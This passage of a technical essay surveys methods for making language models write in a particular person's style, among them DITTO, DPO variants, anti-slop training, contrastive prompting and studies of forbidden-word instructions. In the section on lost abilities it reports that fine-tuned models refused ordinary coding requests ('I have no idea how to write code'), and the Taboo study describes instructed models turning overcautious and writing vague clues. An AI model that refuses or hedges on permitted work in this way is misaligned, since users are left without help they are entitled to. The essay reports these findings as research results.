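A study with human judges gave similar results. Sixteen participants, many of them PhD students used to prompting, each chose four email tasks. For two of the tasks, they wrote two emails each. They could edit a draft by GPT-4, and they typically changed nearly half of it. For the other two tasks, they compared emails from five methods without knowing which method had produced which email. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and supervised fine-tuning won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the participant's emails in the prompt, 46.9%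 with a prompt the participant had written and refined, and 27.3% with neither. Words from stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well" were much more common in the prompted emails than in DITTO's.

The participants' own prompts did slightly worse than their examples, which supports the idea that people can show what they want better than they can describe it. But all the prompted emails came from GPT-4 and all the fine-tuned ones from Mistral, so the 17-point gap reflects the difference between the models as well as the methods. People who were tired of GPT-4's style might have preferred almost any other model that could copy their emails.

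Stronger prompts did not match DITTO in the author tests. GPT-4's win rate against DITTO stayed well below 50% however many of the seven texts its prompt contained. When Shaikh and colleagues added "Do not generate output that is GPT-like" to the prompt, the win rates of few-shot prompting fell by 4 percentage points. Adding more than seven texts may not help either. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested prompts with up to 20 excerpts from an author, and imitation was best with five.

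To test whether the trained-in assistant manner held prompting back, Shaikh and colleagues repeated the comparison with the base version of Mistral, which lacks that manner. Prompting did even worse, winning only 9.4% of comparisons with DITTO, and supervised fine-tuning won 10.4%. The researchers suspect that a base model can't learn both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person from a handful of texts. If so, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the assistant manner.

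The difference between the base and chat models does fit their position. On the base model, prompting and supervised fine-tuning scored about the same, as they did when Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the same good examples both ways. On the chat model, supervised fine-tuning scored clearly higher. We would expect this if a trained-in style hinders prompting more than it hinders fine-tuning, although scores near 10% leave little room for a difference to appear.

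### Fresh negatives and lost abilities

Much of DITTO's advantage depends on resampling. When Shaikh and colleagues generated all the negatives at the start, the win rate on the students' writing fell from 70.1% to 57.3%, close to what supervised fine-tuning achieved in the main test. This is consistent with the loss, since pairs that the model has already separated barely change the weights. Leaving out the older answers reduced the win rate to 63.6%, and leaving out the pairs of two model answers reduced it to 68.1%.

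Replacing the reference model with the current model in every round was the most damaging change, cutting the win rate to 45.8%. Each replacement resets the margin to zero and lets the model drift further from where it began. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that the model, with seven texts to learn from, then overfits, learning them too closely to write well about anything else. Running more than six rounds also made the results worse.

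Extra negatives are easy to generate, and increasing them from two to ten per text raised the win rate by 21% in relative terms. Adding a second and third text from the author improved the win rate by about 12%, and four more brought the total gain to only 15%. Someone with three good emails could therefore get most of DITTO's benefit. Authors whose texts were more alike also tended to gain more over prompting (a correlation of 0.42).

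The training also damaged other abilities. Models trained to write like one person often refused to write programs, answering "I have no idea how to write code." For one author, Shaikh and colleagues found that training reduced the share of programming problems the model solved at the first attempt from 31% to 13%.

The remedy relies on the fact that DITTO trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights that software can switch off. The original model first receives each request together with the author's texts and decides whether the adapter suits the request. With this step in place, the score returned to 31%. But a programming problem is easy to tell from a personal email. The right choice would be less obvious if Sam asked for a summary of the September figures to send to Dana, and the test did not cover such cases.

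### Which negatives are worth training on

A pair can reduce the loss without making the model's writing better for the user. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, work out when it will help. Suppose that q(y) is the score the user would give an answer, and that the updates from the two answers are of similar size and nearly unrelated in direction. At the start of training, one DPO step then changes the user's expected score by about

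(C · β / 2) · ( q(y⁺) − q(y⁻) )

where C is a positive constant. The gain depends on how much the user really prefers the first answer. Some automatic methods instead choose as the winner the answer whose probability has risen most relative to the reference model, and as the loser the one whose probability has risen least. The user may care little about that difference, or may even prefer the loser.

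In an experiment by Shaikh and colleagues, one of them labelled 500 pairs of answers, both written by the model. Training on these pairs never came close to matching DITTO trained on four of that person's emails. Even when they drew the pairs from a model already fine-tuned on the four emails, matching DITTO would have taken more than 500 labels. The data came from a single person, but the result makes sense, because choosing the better of two stock emails gives the model very little information about an email it would never have written.

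Using the person's own text as the winner solves only half of the problem, because some of the supposed losers may also be good. SPIN, an earlier self-play method by Chen and colleagues, shares this weakness with DITTO. In each round, the model writes its own answers, and training then widens the gap between these and the human ones (*Triplets Better Than Pairs*, 2026). *FormulaSPIN* (2026) gives an example from spreadsheets. If the reference answer is SUM(A1:A5), plain SPIN penalises A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, even though it produces the same result. In the same way, DITTO treats a draft that Sam would happily have sent as a bad example just because Sam didn't write it.

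SPIN also becomes unstable as the model's answers approach the human ones. Once they match, the two terms in its loss cancel, and the loss is the same for every setting of the weights. To avoid this, *SPACE* (2025) proposes a loss that treats human and model-written answers separately. SPIN was designed for thousands of human answers, which may explain why it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with only seven.

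In *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) try to remove the false negatives with a method called Self-Contrast. After supervised fine-tuning of Mistral-7B, they had it write 32 or 64 answers to each request. They used embeddings to discard the answers closest in meaning to the human answer, since these might be good. On two general datasets, they discarded three-quarters of the answers. They then ran DPO with 1, 8 or 16 of the remaining answers as negatives for each human answer.

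The MT-Bench scores for these datasets were:

| Training | UltraChat, 16,000 requests | Nectar, 18,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.90 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, one round, one random negative | 6.55 | 7.06 |
| Self-Contrast, 1 negative | 6.75 | 7.28 |
| Self-Contrast, 8 negatives | 6.88 | 7.39 |
| Self-Contrast, 16 negatives | 6.87 | 7.41 |

Filtering the negatives contributed more than increasing their number, although Liu and colleagues emphasise the number. Replacing one random negative with one filtered negative raised the score by about 0.2, and going from one filtered negative to 16 raised it by a little over 0.1. On Nectar, a single filtered negative did slightly better than DPO on the dataset's own ranked pairs, which scored 7.22.

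Their argument for using many negatives assumes that good answers to a request are much alike while bad ones vary. Training on an answer shifts the model's weights in some direction. If the shifts from good and bad answers are independent, and those from bad answers have three times the standard deviation, then by their formula one good answer with 16 negatives is worth about six ordinary pairs of one good and one bad answer. Adding more negatives can't raise that value above ten pairs. If good and bad answers vary equally, the limit is two pairs.

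Default outputs may well fall near the lower limit. The stock emails a model writes for Sam are all much the same, so a sixteenth example adds little to the first. DITTO still did better with ten negatives than with two, perhaps because it kept sampling them from a model that was changing.

The filter may also suit general quality better than personal style. An answer close in meaning to Sam's email could be the most useful negative, since it would say the same things in the model's manner, but Self-Contrast would probably discard it. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) takes the opposite approach to training a model to speak as a fictional character. The method deletes the character's typical vocabulary from the prompt and uses the blander reply as the negative. It also drops pairs in which one reply is much longer than the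 other, so that the model can't learn length in place of style. Sam's two emails differ a good deal in length, so they might have failed that check.

*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) provides separate evidence that bad answers can teach a model more than good ones. Researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on incorrect answers, then chose the option that the first copy favoured most relative to the second. During one phase of training, the incorrect answers improved accuracy far more than the correct ones. Unlike the stock email, which is merely unwanted, those negatives were factually wrong.

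### Training against a phrase where it begins

DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, including the parts nobody objects to. In the stock email, Dana's name, the deadline and the correct request all lose probability along with the greeting. A narrower method is possible for surface habits.

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) look for words and phrases that a model uses far more often than people do. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared over 85,000 times as often as in human text. Their software checks the text as the model writes. When a listed phrase appears, the software goes back to the token where the phrase began, lowers that token's probability and has the model generate again from there. This removed every listed phrase without reducing the quality of the writing, but it slowed generation by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the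 list.

To avoid the delay, they turned each of these corrections into training data. Suppose a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model is about to write "Elara". The training record for this correction contains the text so far, "Elara" as the rejected word-piece, and several plausible alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya". Their training method, FTPO, raises the scores of the alternatives relative to the rejected one and stops once an alternative leads by a set amount. It also penalises changes to the scores of all other word-pieces.

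Paech and colleagues also ran DPO on the same pairs. With 2,000 listed patterns, FTPO removed 92% of their occurrences, and GPT-5's score for the quality of Gemma's writing rose from 67.8 to 68.9. DPO removed 82%, and the score fell to 63.0. With 8,000 patterns, FTPO removed 83% and DPO removed 81%, but the quality score was 67.5 after FTPO and 54.6 after DPO. DPO also reduced the variety of vocabulary by about a quarter.

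DPO did poorly partly because of its settings. With β raised from 0.1 to 1.0, which holds the model closer to the reference, DPO did almost no harm to quality, but on a list of 1,000 patterns it removed only 75%, compared with 94% for FTPO. FTPO's automatic stop appears to protect the model, since quality fell sharply to 19.6 without it.

This method can correct only faults that can be listed. It would remove "I hope this email finds you well" but would not move the clause about the total to the front. Even for phrases, one pass isn't enough, because new favourites can replace the old ones, as mustard replaced ketchup when models chose a condiment. To catch these, the software generates a second set of texts with the first list banned. Paech and colleagues did not test a prompt that lists the unwanted phrases, so their results don't show how much of this a user could achieve without training.

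### The missing comparison

The DITTO results leave the same question open on a larger scale, because the few-shot prompts contained the author's texts but no bad examples. The table below averages the Mistral 7B results over both groups of authors and sorts them by what the model received and whether it came in the prompt or through fine-tuning.

| | Good examples only | Good examples and the model's own bad ones |
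|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 43.6% | not tested |
| In the weights | 65.3% | 77.1% |

DITTO leads prompting by 33.5 points. Training on the good examples alone accounts for 21.7 of them, and the other 11.8 come from the synthetic negatives and the additional training that uses them. These figures don't show whether negatives in the prompt would have helped as much, made no difference, or made the results worse. The experiment therefore shows that DITTO does better than ordinary few-shot prompting, but not that fine-tuning makes better use of bad examples than a prompt can.

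*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to filling the empty cell. Its method, TICL, follows DITTO's procedure but puts the results in the prompt. The model writes an answer, compares it with the author's text, and explains the difference. If it judges its answer to be worse than the author's, the answer and explanation are added to the prompt as a labelled bad example, and the process repeats. Cho and colleagues used the same two collections of writing, with seven training texts per author, and GPT-4o judged which output was closer to the author's style.

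On the students' writing, GPT-4o with TICL beat DITTO in 53.0% of comparisons, and Claude 3 Sonnet with TICL beat it in 79.5%. But TICL ran on these large models and DITTO on Mistral 7B, so the results don't show that prompting Claude is better than fine-tuning it would be. Claude won only 12.0% of comparisons with no examples and 74.0% with good examples alone, so most of its lead didn't come from the bad ones. Such a large change from seven texts is hard to reconcile with the claim that examples can't overcome a trained-in manner, at least if that claim covers every chat model.

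*HyPerAlign* (2025) also reports mostly high win rates over DITTO for prompts containing rules that a model inferred from an author's texts. But the judge was also given these rules as its criteria, which favoured outputs written to follow them. For one student, the win rate ranged from 8% to 100% depending on which model was prompted with the rules.

The worst recent result for prompting comes from *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026), in which Qwen 3 32B wrote blog posts in the style of 50 real bloggers. One prompt contained five of the blogger's posts. Another contained some of the blogger's posts, posts by three other people under the label "avoid these styles", and statistics about the blogger's prose. Sawant measured similarity with LUAR, a model trained to recognise authors. The first prompt scored 0.508, the one with bad examples 0.494, and a prompt with no information about the blogger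 0.484. Posts by two different people averaged 0.626, so the model's imitations were, on average, less similar to the blogger's writing than a random stranger's posts would be.

Sawant concludes that closing the gap probably requires training but did not test a fine-tuned model. We would also expect the bad examples to have little effect, because they were posts by other bloggers. Such a post differs from the model's default output about as much as the target's own posts do, so labelling it bad gives little evidence against the default. The model's own attempt at the post would have been more informative, and DITTO and TICL use such attempts as their bad examples.

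As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares prompting and fine-tuning using the same negatives and the same model. In a simple design, one current open-weight chat model would write the negatives, and researchers would test all four cells of the table using the same texts from each author and human judges. The negatives should come from the model under test, because Cho and colleagues found that whole prompts did not transfer between models. When GPT-4o used the prompt that TICL had built for Claude, its win rate against the authors' real texts fell from 31.0% to 18.3%, below its score with good examples only.

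In preliminary tests, Cho and colleagues tried TICL on Mistral 7B Instruct, the same model that had been fine-tuned successfully with DITTO. They reported poor results, though without figures, because the model kept writing in the style of the examples labelled bad.

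## The case against showing the model what to avoid

Opponents of showing bad examples think a label is often too weak to stop the model from copying them. Any text in a prompt tends to make similar text more likely, an effect researchers call priming, a term from psychology. A stock email in Sam's prompt makes the model more likely to write another one, and the label "low-rated" has to counteract about fifty words of fluent text. Mistral 7B Instruct kept copying the examples labelled bad, as opponents would expect.

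The Bayesian account has no term for priming. With one added, a labelled bad email has two opposed effects:

change in log odds(wanted) = effect of the label − effect of the text

In Sam's case, one good email had raised the log odds of the wanted manner to −1.6, a probability of 17%. Suppose Sam then adds a bad email, whose label raises the log odds by 2.0 and whose text lowers them by 0.5. The log odds rise to −0.1, a probability of 48%. If the label instead adds 0.5 and the text subtracts 2.0, the log odds fall to −3.1, a probability of 4%. These numbers are invented to show how the same bad email could help with one model and do harm with another.

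### What model developers advise

Developers of the main commercial models mostly side with the opponents. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for users of its Gemini models, advises that examples of a pattern to follow work better than examples of one to avoid. It illustrates this with two prompts about haiku. One forbids ending with a question and includes a haiku that ends with one. The other asks for an assertion at the end and includes a haiku that does this. This compares a bad example alone with a good example alone, which isn't the choice Sam faces.

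Elsewhere in the same guide, Google uses something much closer to a contrastive pair. When Google asked the model to pick the better of two explanations of how snow forms, it picked the longer one. Google then added two examples, each with a long and a short explanation and the short one marked as the answer, and the model picked the shorter explanation of snow. However, the model only had to choose an answer, which is easier than writing one.

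Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* similarly advises that examples of suitably concise writing tend to reduce wordiness better than negative examples or instructions about what not to do. It also notes that the model defaults to cream backgrounds, serif type and terracotta accents in web design, and that telling it "don't use cream" tends to produce another fixed palette. Anthropic recommends specifying a palette or having the model propose four directions for the user to choose from.

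In the cream example, the model does stop using cream, so this is not a case of priming. The instruction fails because it doesn't specify a replacement, so the model uses its next default, much as models chose mustard when they didn't choose ketchup.

*Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's general guide for models up to Claude Fable 5.2, does describe priming. A prompt's formatting may influence the answer's, so Anthropic suggests removing markdown (the symbols that mark headings, bullets and bold type) from the prompt to get less of it back. The guide recommends asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of forbidding markdown. But Anthropic's sample prompts contain "DO NOT" and "NEVER". One lists fonts to avoid, such as Inter and Arial, and tells the model that it still tends to converge on another font, Space Grotesk.

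OpenAI's best practices for prompts include a similar rule, "Instead of just saying what not to do, say what to do instead". Its improved prompt for a customer-service agent keeps the ban on asking for personal information and adds a help page where the agent can send the customer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* mixes positive and negative instructions in its sample prompts and gives no general warning against negative ones.

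Some of the developers' objections to prohibitions are unrelated to priming. In its guide to Gemini 3 models, Google warns that a model can apply a broad instruction such as "do not infer" too widely and fail at basic logic or arithmetic. Google also recommends putting prohibitions at the end of a complex prompt, because a model may ignore them if they come too early.

Anthropic cut prohibitions from Claude Code, its programming tool, for a different reason. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the old rules had been wrong for some requests and had clashed with what users asked for. The company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. It replaced a set of rules against long comments with one sentence asking for code that matches the code around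 it. It also found that examples of how to use a tool confined these models to a narrow range of uses. If that holds for writing too, it is a reason to avoid good examples as well as bad ones.

The developers have seen far more prompts than any researcher, but they publish no measurements with this advice. Most of the advice also supports a narrower claim than the opponents make, namely that a prohibition needs a positive alternative beside it, which a contrastive pair provides.

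### Forbidding a single word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses a word after being told not to. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one natural single-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The prompts covered idioms, facts, common sense, everyday descriptions and surreal scenes. Rana measured the probability that the model would give the natural answer, which the paper calls semantic pressure and writes as P₀. Rana then added "Do not use the word", followed by that answer, to each prompt and sampled 16 responses to each, 40,000 in all.

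The forbidden word appeared in 5% of the responses when P₀ was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. The fitted formula is

p(forbidden word appears) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. For a word with a P₀ of 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67, which gives a probability of 6%. For a word with a P₀ of 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the probability is 39%. The ban therefore fails most often for the words that most need it, though even there it prevents more than half of the uses. The formula describes averages, and individual prompts with the same P₀ differed widely.

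A prompt counted as a failure if the model's most likely response under the ban contained the forbidden word. This happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. These failures might look like priming, since the instruction itself contains the word. Rana tested this by comparing the word's probability with and without the ban.

| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
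| Raised it | 27% | 13% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less | 33% | 33% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 40% | 54% |

The ban raised the banned word's probability in only about a quarter of failures, so priming was not the main cause. The probability also rose in about 240 successes, compared with about 170 failures, so a word could become more likely and still not appear. Rana concludes that priming is real, but that most failures happen because the ban doesn't lower the probability enough. Among words with a P₀ of 0.8 or more, the ban lowered the probability by 0.90 in successes and by only 0.19 in failures.

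Part of that gap comes from the definition of failure, as Rana acknowledges, because a word can't be the model's most likely response unless its probability under the ban is high. So when a word was unlikely before the ban, nearly all failures must involve a rise in its probability. Among the prompts with a P₀ below 0.2, the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average in the 62 failures and lowered it by 0.02 in the other 942 prompts. Weighted by the number of prompts, the two effects roughly cancel.

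On average, then, the ban didn't help with words the model was unlikely to use anyway. Similarly, showing the model a rude email labelled as low-rated might do Sam more harm than good, because the text could still prime the model to write rudely.

Rana also looked for the cause inside the model, in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it also did so in 93% of successes, so this imbalance does not explain the failures.

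In a second, more informative test, Rana ran each of 250 prompts with and without the ban, then copied the internal state from the run without the ban into the run with it, one layer at a time. In successes, replacing the last layer's state raised the word's probability by 0.38, so the suppression was located there. In failures, replacing the late layers' states lowered the probability by up to 0.15, as if the ban had made the word more likely. The 0.15 figure probably exaggerates priming, because the 250 prompts included equal numbers from each range of P₀. This made failures with unlikely words, where priming is typical, much more common than in the full set.

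Rana suggests describing a forbidden word instead of naming it, for example by banning all cities instead of Paris, but did not test this.

### Mention, blocking and editing

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tests a larger set of models, nine open ones ranging from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. The title refers to a 1987 psychology experiment in which people who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one. Each of the 5,000 prompts gave a topic and an instruction not to mention a certain word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The researchers then measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next.

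In most of the models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction to avoid it than after the longest filler text, an effect Mann and colleagues call rebound. Rebound was strongest when the filler was about the same topic and weakest when it repeated earlier text. Only GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

The comparison can't show that the prohibition caused the rebound. A word is more likely to appear ten words after its last use than a thousand words after it, whether or not an instruction forbids it. Separating the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it would require prompts that mention the word without forbidding it. The finding still matters for Sam, because the argument against bad examples only requires that mentioning a word makes the model more likely to use it. But several of the nine models were base models, which aren't trained to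 follow instructions.

The best evidence on newer models comes from *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), which had two open models play the party game Taboo in Italian with 194 cards. In Taboo, a player describes a word so that others can guess it, without using any of the five related words printed on the card. The models were Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, which can write out its reasoning before it answers.

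Candussio and colleagues compared several ways of keeping forbidden words out of the descriptions. They listed the words in the prompt, or blocked them during generation, either by banning all related word-pieces in advance or by checking each finished word and going back if it broke the rule, much as the Antislop software does. For Gemma, they also edited the model's internal representations by finding the feature that responded most strongly to each forbidden word and pushing the model's activations away from it, without naming the words in the prompt. The table gives the share of descriptions that followed the rules.

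| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | between 24.7% and 34.0% | 24.7% |
| Words listed in the prompt | 91.2% | 97.4% | 72.2% |
| Blocked in advance | 98.5% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| Blocked word by word | 96.4% | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| Internal editing | about 56% | not tested | not tested |

Listing the words to avoid made the descriptions far better than no restriction did, which is evidence against priming being the main effect of naming a word. Gemma also followed the rules much more often with the words in its prompt than when internal editing suppressed them without naming them. Blocking did not reach 100% mainly because the models sometimes wrote the target word itself, which also breaks the rules.

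Reasoning made gpt-oss-20b much better at following the prompt. A model that drafts and checks its answer can remove a forbidden word before replying. This is encouraging for Sam, since Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent Anthropic models always have reasoning switched on.

However, the descriptions from prompted models were the hardest to guess from. People guessed the target word from 23% of them, compared with 31% of those from the edited model and 38% of those written with blocking. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instructed model becomes overcautious and writes vague clues, while blocking forces it to find a precise paraphrase. The samples were small, with eight guessers and 80 cards, but the result suggests a risk that counting forbidden words would not reveal. A model that avoids everything in Sam's low-rated email might write a bland email instead of one like Sam's.

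### Whether the labels have any effect

Listing forbidden words in a prompt tells the model not to use them, whereas Sam's labels only describe two emails. A model could pick up the subject, length and tone of the examples without using the labels.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gave some early support to this case by reporting that the labels in few-shot prompts hardly mattered. The prompts contained examples of classification tasks, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Models including GPT-3 lost little accuracy when these labels were random instead of correct. The models seemed to use the examples to identify the task and the possible answers, and to rely on their training to choose among those answers.

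Two later studies found that labels do matter. Wei and colleagues, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), flipped every label, so that good reviews were labelled negative and bad ones positive. Small models still classified reviews in the ordinary way, while large models followed the flipped labels much more. In 2024 Kossen, Gal and Rainforth found that labels in the prompt almost always affect a model's predictions but do not easily override the preferences it acquired in training.

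The results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. When there are two possible labels, random labels are right about half the time, so they don't consistently support either reading of the task. The model then falls back on its existing knowledge, which is usually right about film reviews, so accuracy stays high. Flipped labels consistently contradict that knowledge, so a model that follows them must be using the labels. Only the larger models did so reliably.

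Sam's labels resemble the flipped ones. Training on raters' preferences has taught the model that a polite, complete, well-organised email is a good one, and Sam labels such an email "low-rated". If the label contradicts what the model would have assumed, Min's experiment has little bearing on Sam's prompt. Wei's is more relevant, and suggests that a small model may disregard the label and a large one may follow it. Wei and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions strengthened their use of labels, but strengthened their reliance on existing knowledge more.

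Sam's labels have one advantage over flipped labels, which describe the reviews falsely. "Low-rated" states a preference, and nothing the model knows rules out that Sam dislikes polite emails. The ConRAS results also suggest that labels have some effect, since much of the benefit depended on the stated order.

### Subtracting the bad examples

If a label is too weak to reverse the effect of a bad example, software can reverse it by arithmetic. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding*, ran a model twice on each question, once after correct examples and once after examples with the wrong labels. Their method then increases the difference between the two predictions:

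new p(y) ∝ p(y | correct examples) · [ p(y | correct examples) / p(y | wrong examples) ]^α

Here y is a possible answer, and α sets how strongly the wrong examples count. Peng and colleagues used α = 1. Suppose the model tends to call unenthusiastic reviews positive. For one such review, it gives "positive" a probability of 55% and "negative" 45% after correct examples, compared with 70% and 30% after wrong ones. The new weights are 0.55 × 0.55/0.70 = 0.43 for "positive" and 0.45 × 0.45/0.30 = 0.68 for "negative". After rescaling, "negative" has a probability of 61% and becomes the answer.

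The calculation works because both runs share the model's existing bias, so comparing the run with correct examples to the run with wrong ones shows what the correct examples change. The bad examples also never appear in the prompt that produces the good prediction, so they can't prime it.

How one makes the wrong examples turned out to matter. Flipping the labels changes how often each label appears in the prompt, which may itself bias the model. Peng and colleagues therefore kept the sequence of labels and replaced each text with one that belonged to a different label. They tried several alternatives on Llama 3.1 8B, with 16 examples in the prompt and seven classification tasks:

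| Second run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, ordinary few-shot prompting | 77.6% |
| No examples | 73.0% |
| Same texts, wrong labels | 77.3% |
| Same labels, mismatched texts | 79.4% |

Subtracting a run without examples made results worse, and subtracting the flipped labels had almost no effect. Accuracy rose only when the subtracted examples differed from the correct ones in a single, controlled way. This is consistent with the earlier argument for using bad emails that closely resemble the good one.

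The gains were uneven. On Qwen2-1.5B the average rose from 72.3% to 75.4%, but almost two-thirds of that increase came from one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Accuracy on that task rose from 72.3% to 86.0%. The gains were smaller when the examples were chosen to be similar to each question. With the best selection method, Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 80.2% to 80.9%.

One could apply the same idea to Sam's emails. The model would write to Tom with Sam's emails as examples, and at each word-piece the software would subtract what the model would have predicted if shown stock emails instead. Tom's name would have a similar probability in both runs, so the subtraction would hardly affect it, while "I hope this email finds you well" would become less likely. Peng and colleagues tested the method only on classification and call text generation an open question. The method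 also needs the model's probabilities for each word-piece, which OpenAI does not provide for GPT-6.2, so Sam could use the method only with an open model.

### From one word to a whole email

The differences between a ban on one word and a labelled pair of emails don't all favour the same method. In Rana's prompts, the forbidden word was the only good answer. A model asked for the capital of France without the word "Paris" has to break the rule, answer wrongly or find a way round the question. Sam's pair creates no such conflict, because the email Sam wants satisfies the request and is included in the prompt. This removes the difficulty that most of the developers' advice addresses, which gives some reason to expect pairs to work better than bans.

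A stock email shown as a bad example gives the model much more to copy than a single word does, because its greeting, order of points, closing and tone can each prime the model to repeat it. The stock style is also harder to avoid than a word such as "Paris", because no simple check would show whether a new email still has it.

For these reasons, the single-word studies can't settle whether Sam should include the bad email. But they make it hard to argue that naming something in a prompt generally makes it more likely to appear. Naming the words greatly reduced their use in the Taboo study, and usually reduced the use of likely words in Rana's. A weaker objection still stands, that some models, especially small ones, may be influenced more by the text of a bad example than by its label. Mistral 7B Instruct behaved that way, though other models have improved with contrastive pairs.

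A direct test would give one model four prompts: Sam's good emails alone, pairs of stock and good emails with correct labels, the same pairs with the labels swapped, and the same pairs without labels. If the labels work, swapping them should make the output more like the stock email. If priming outweighs the labels, the three prompts that contain stock emails should produce similar writing, and all three should do worse than the good emails alone.

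## Whether the model can tell good examples from bad

Even a model that follows the labels learns from them only which of the two emails Sam prefers. It still has to work out why, and then use the answer. The case for contrastive pairs therefore rests on three premises:

1. The model detects the difference that matters to Sam.
2. It carries that difference, and not some other one, to a new request.
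3. It acts on the difference while it writes.

The email to Tom shows how each premise could fail. The client has moved Friday's call to nine, and Tom only has to join for the budget. Sam would probably open with the second fact: "Tom, the budget is the only part of Friday's call you need." If the model detects nothing important in the emails to Dana, it writes Tom the stock email. If it detects only that Sam's email is shorter, it writes something like "Tom, Friday's call is now at nine. Please join for the budget." A model that can name Sam's rule when asked may still put the time first when it writes the email.

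### Choosing the better text without examples

Several benchmarks test detection by having a model pick the better of two texts without seeing any examples. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. Twenty models wrote the texts. An automatic check removed those with serious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. The pairs are therefore much like Sam's, in that both texts are acceptable but one is preferred.

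Fourteen models chose the annotators' favourite 53.9% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Ying and colleagues call this average no better than chance, but individual models differed by more than sampling error would explain. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7% and OpenAI's o3 48.1%, while the standard error of a score on 1,200 English pairs is only about 1.4 points. Sam's emails would fall under functional documents, a category that includes letters, reports and proposals. In that category, the fourteen models averaged about 62% in English and 46% in Chinese.

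Some of the worst scores are evidence that models can detect a difference between good and bad examples. On English scripts, three models agreed with the annotators only 17.4% of the time, while a model that couldn't tell the texts apart would agree about half the time. The percentages suggest a set of 23 pairs, so they are imprecise, but these models apparently could tell the texts apart and usually chose the one the annotators rejected. This is more hopeful for Sam than if the models couldn't detect a difference, because a label can contradict a model's preference but can't supply an ability it lacks.

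Scores were higher in *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on 2,480 pairs of stories posted on a Reddit forum. In each pair, the preferred story had clearly more upvotes despite being online for less time. Fein and colleagues balanced the pairs so that the longer story won no more often than the shorter one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the votes 73% of the time, and small open models agreed 56–60% of the time. Training on 43,827 other pairs brought small models up to 78%. The stories therefore contain more information about readers' preferences than an untrained judge uses, but Sam has far fewer pairs to train on.

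It is unclear whether judges should reason before they choose. Fein and colleagues' trained judges scored lower, at 72%, when they wrote out their reasoning first. But the best score on WritingPreferenceBench, 81.8%, came from a small model trained to reason before judging. That is one model's score in English, although Ying and colleagues present it as the result for such models in general. The other two such models scored 56.8% and 62.5%.

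Newer models have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a sample of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The last column below follows from the other two, because a judge that reverses its verdict when the order changes is right in exactly one of the two orders.

| Judge | Agreed with annotators | Verdict changed with the order | Agreed, when the verdict did not change |
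|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.7% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar scores for different reasons. DeepSeek usually picked the text in a certain position, but when it chose the same text in both orders, it was right 72% of the time. Kimi nearly always chose the same text in both orders but barely agreed with the annotators, so its preferences are consistent but differ from theirs. Adding written criteria to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's score by 4.6 points and made almost no difference to the others. Chen and colleagues published these results in June 2026, so later models such as GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 may do better.

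Models are much more reliable when they are asked about a specific property of a text. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model and human annotators labelled 100 stories for six properties, including genre, style and tone. The model agreed with the annotators 89.9% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. So a low score on the preference benchmarks may mean that the model can identify the properties of both texts but doesn't know which properties readers value, which is what labelled examples are supposed to show it.

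### Familiar text and claimed authors

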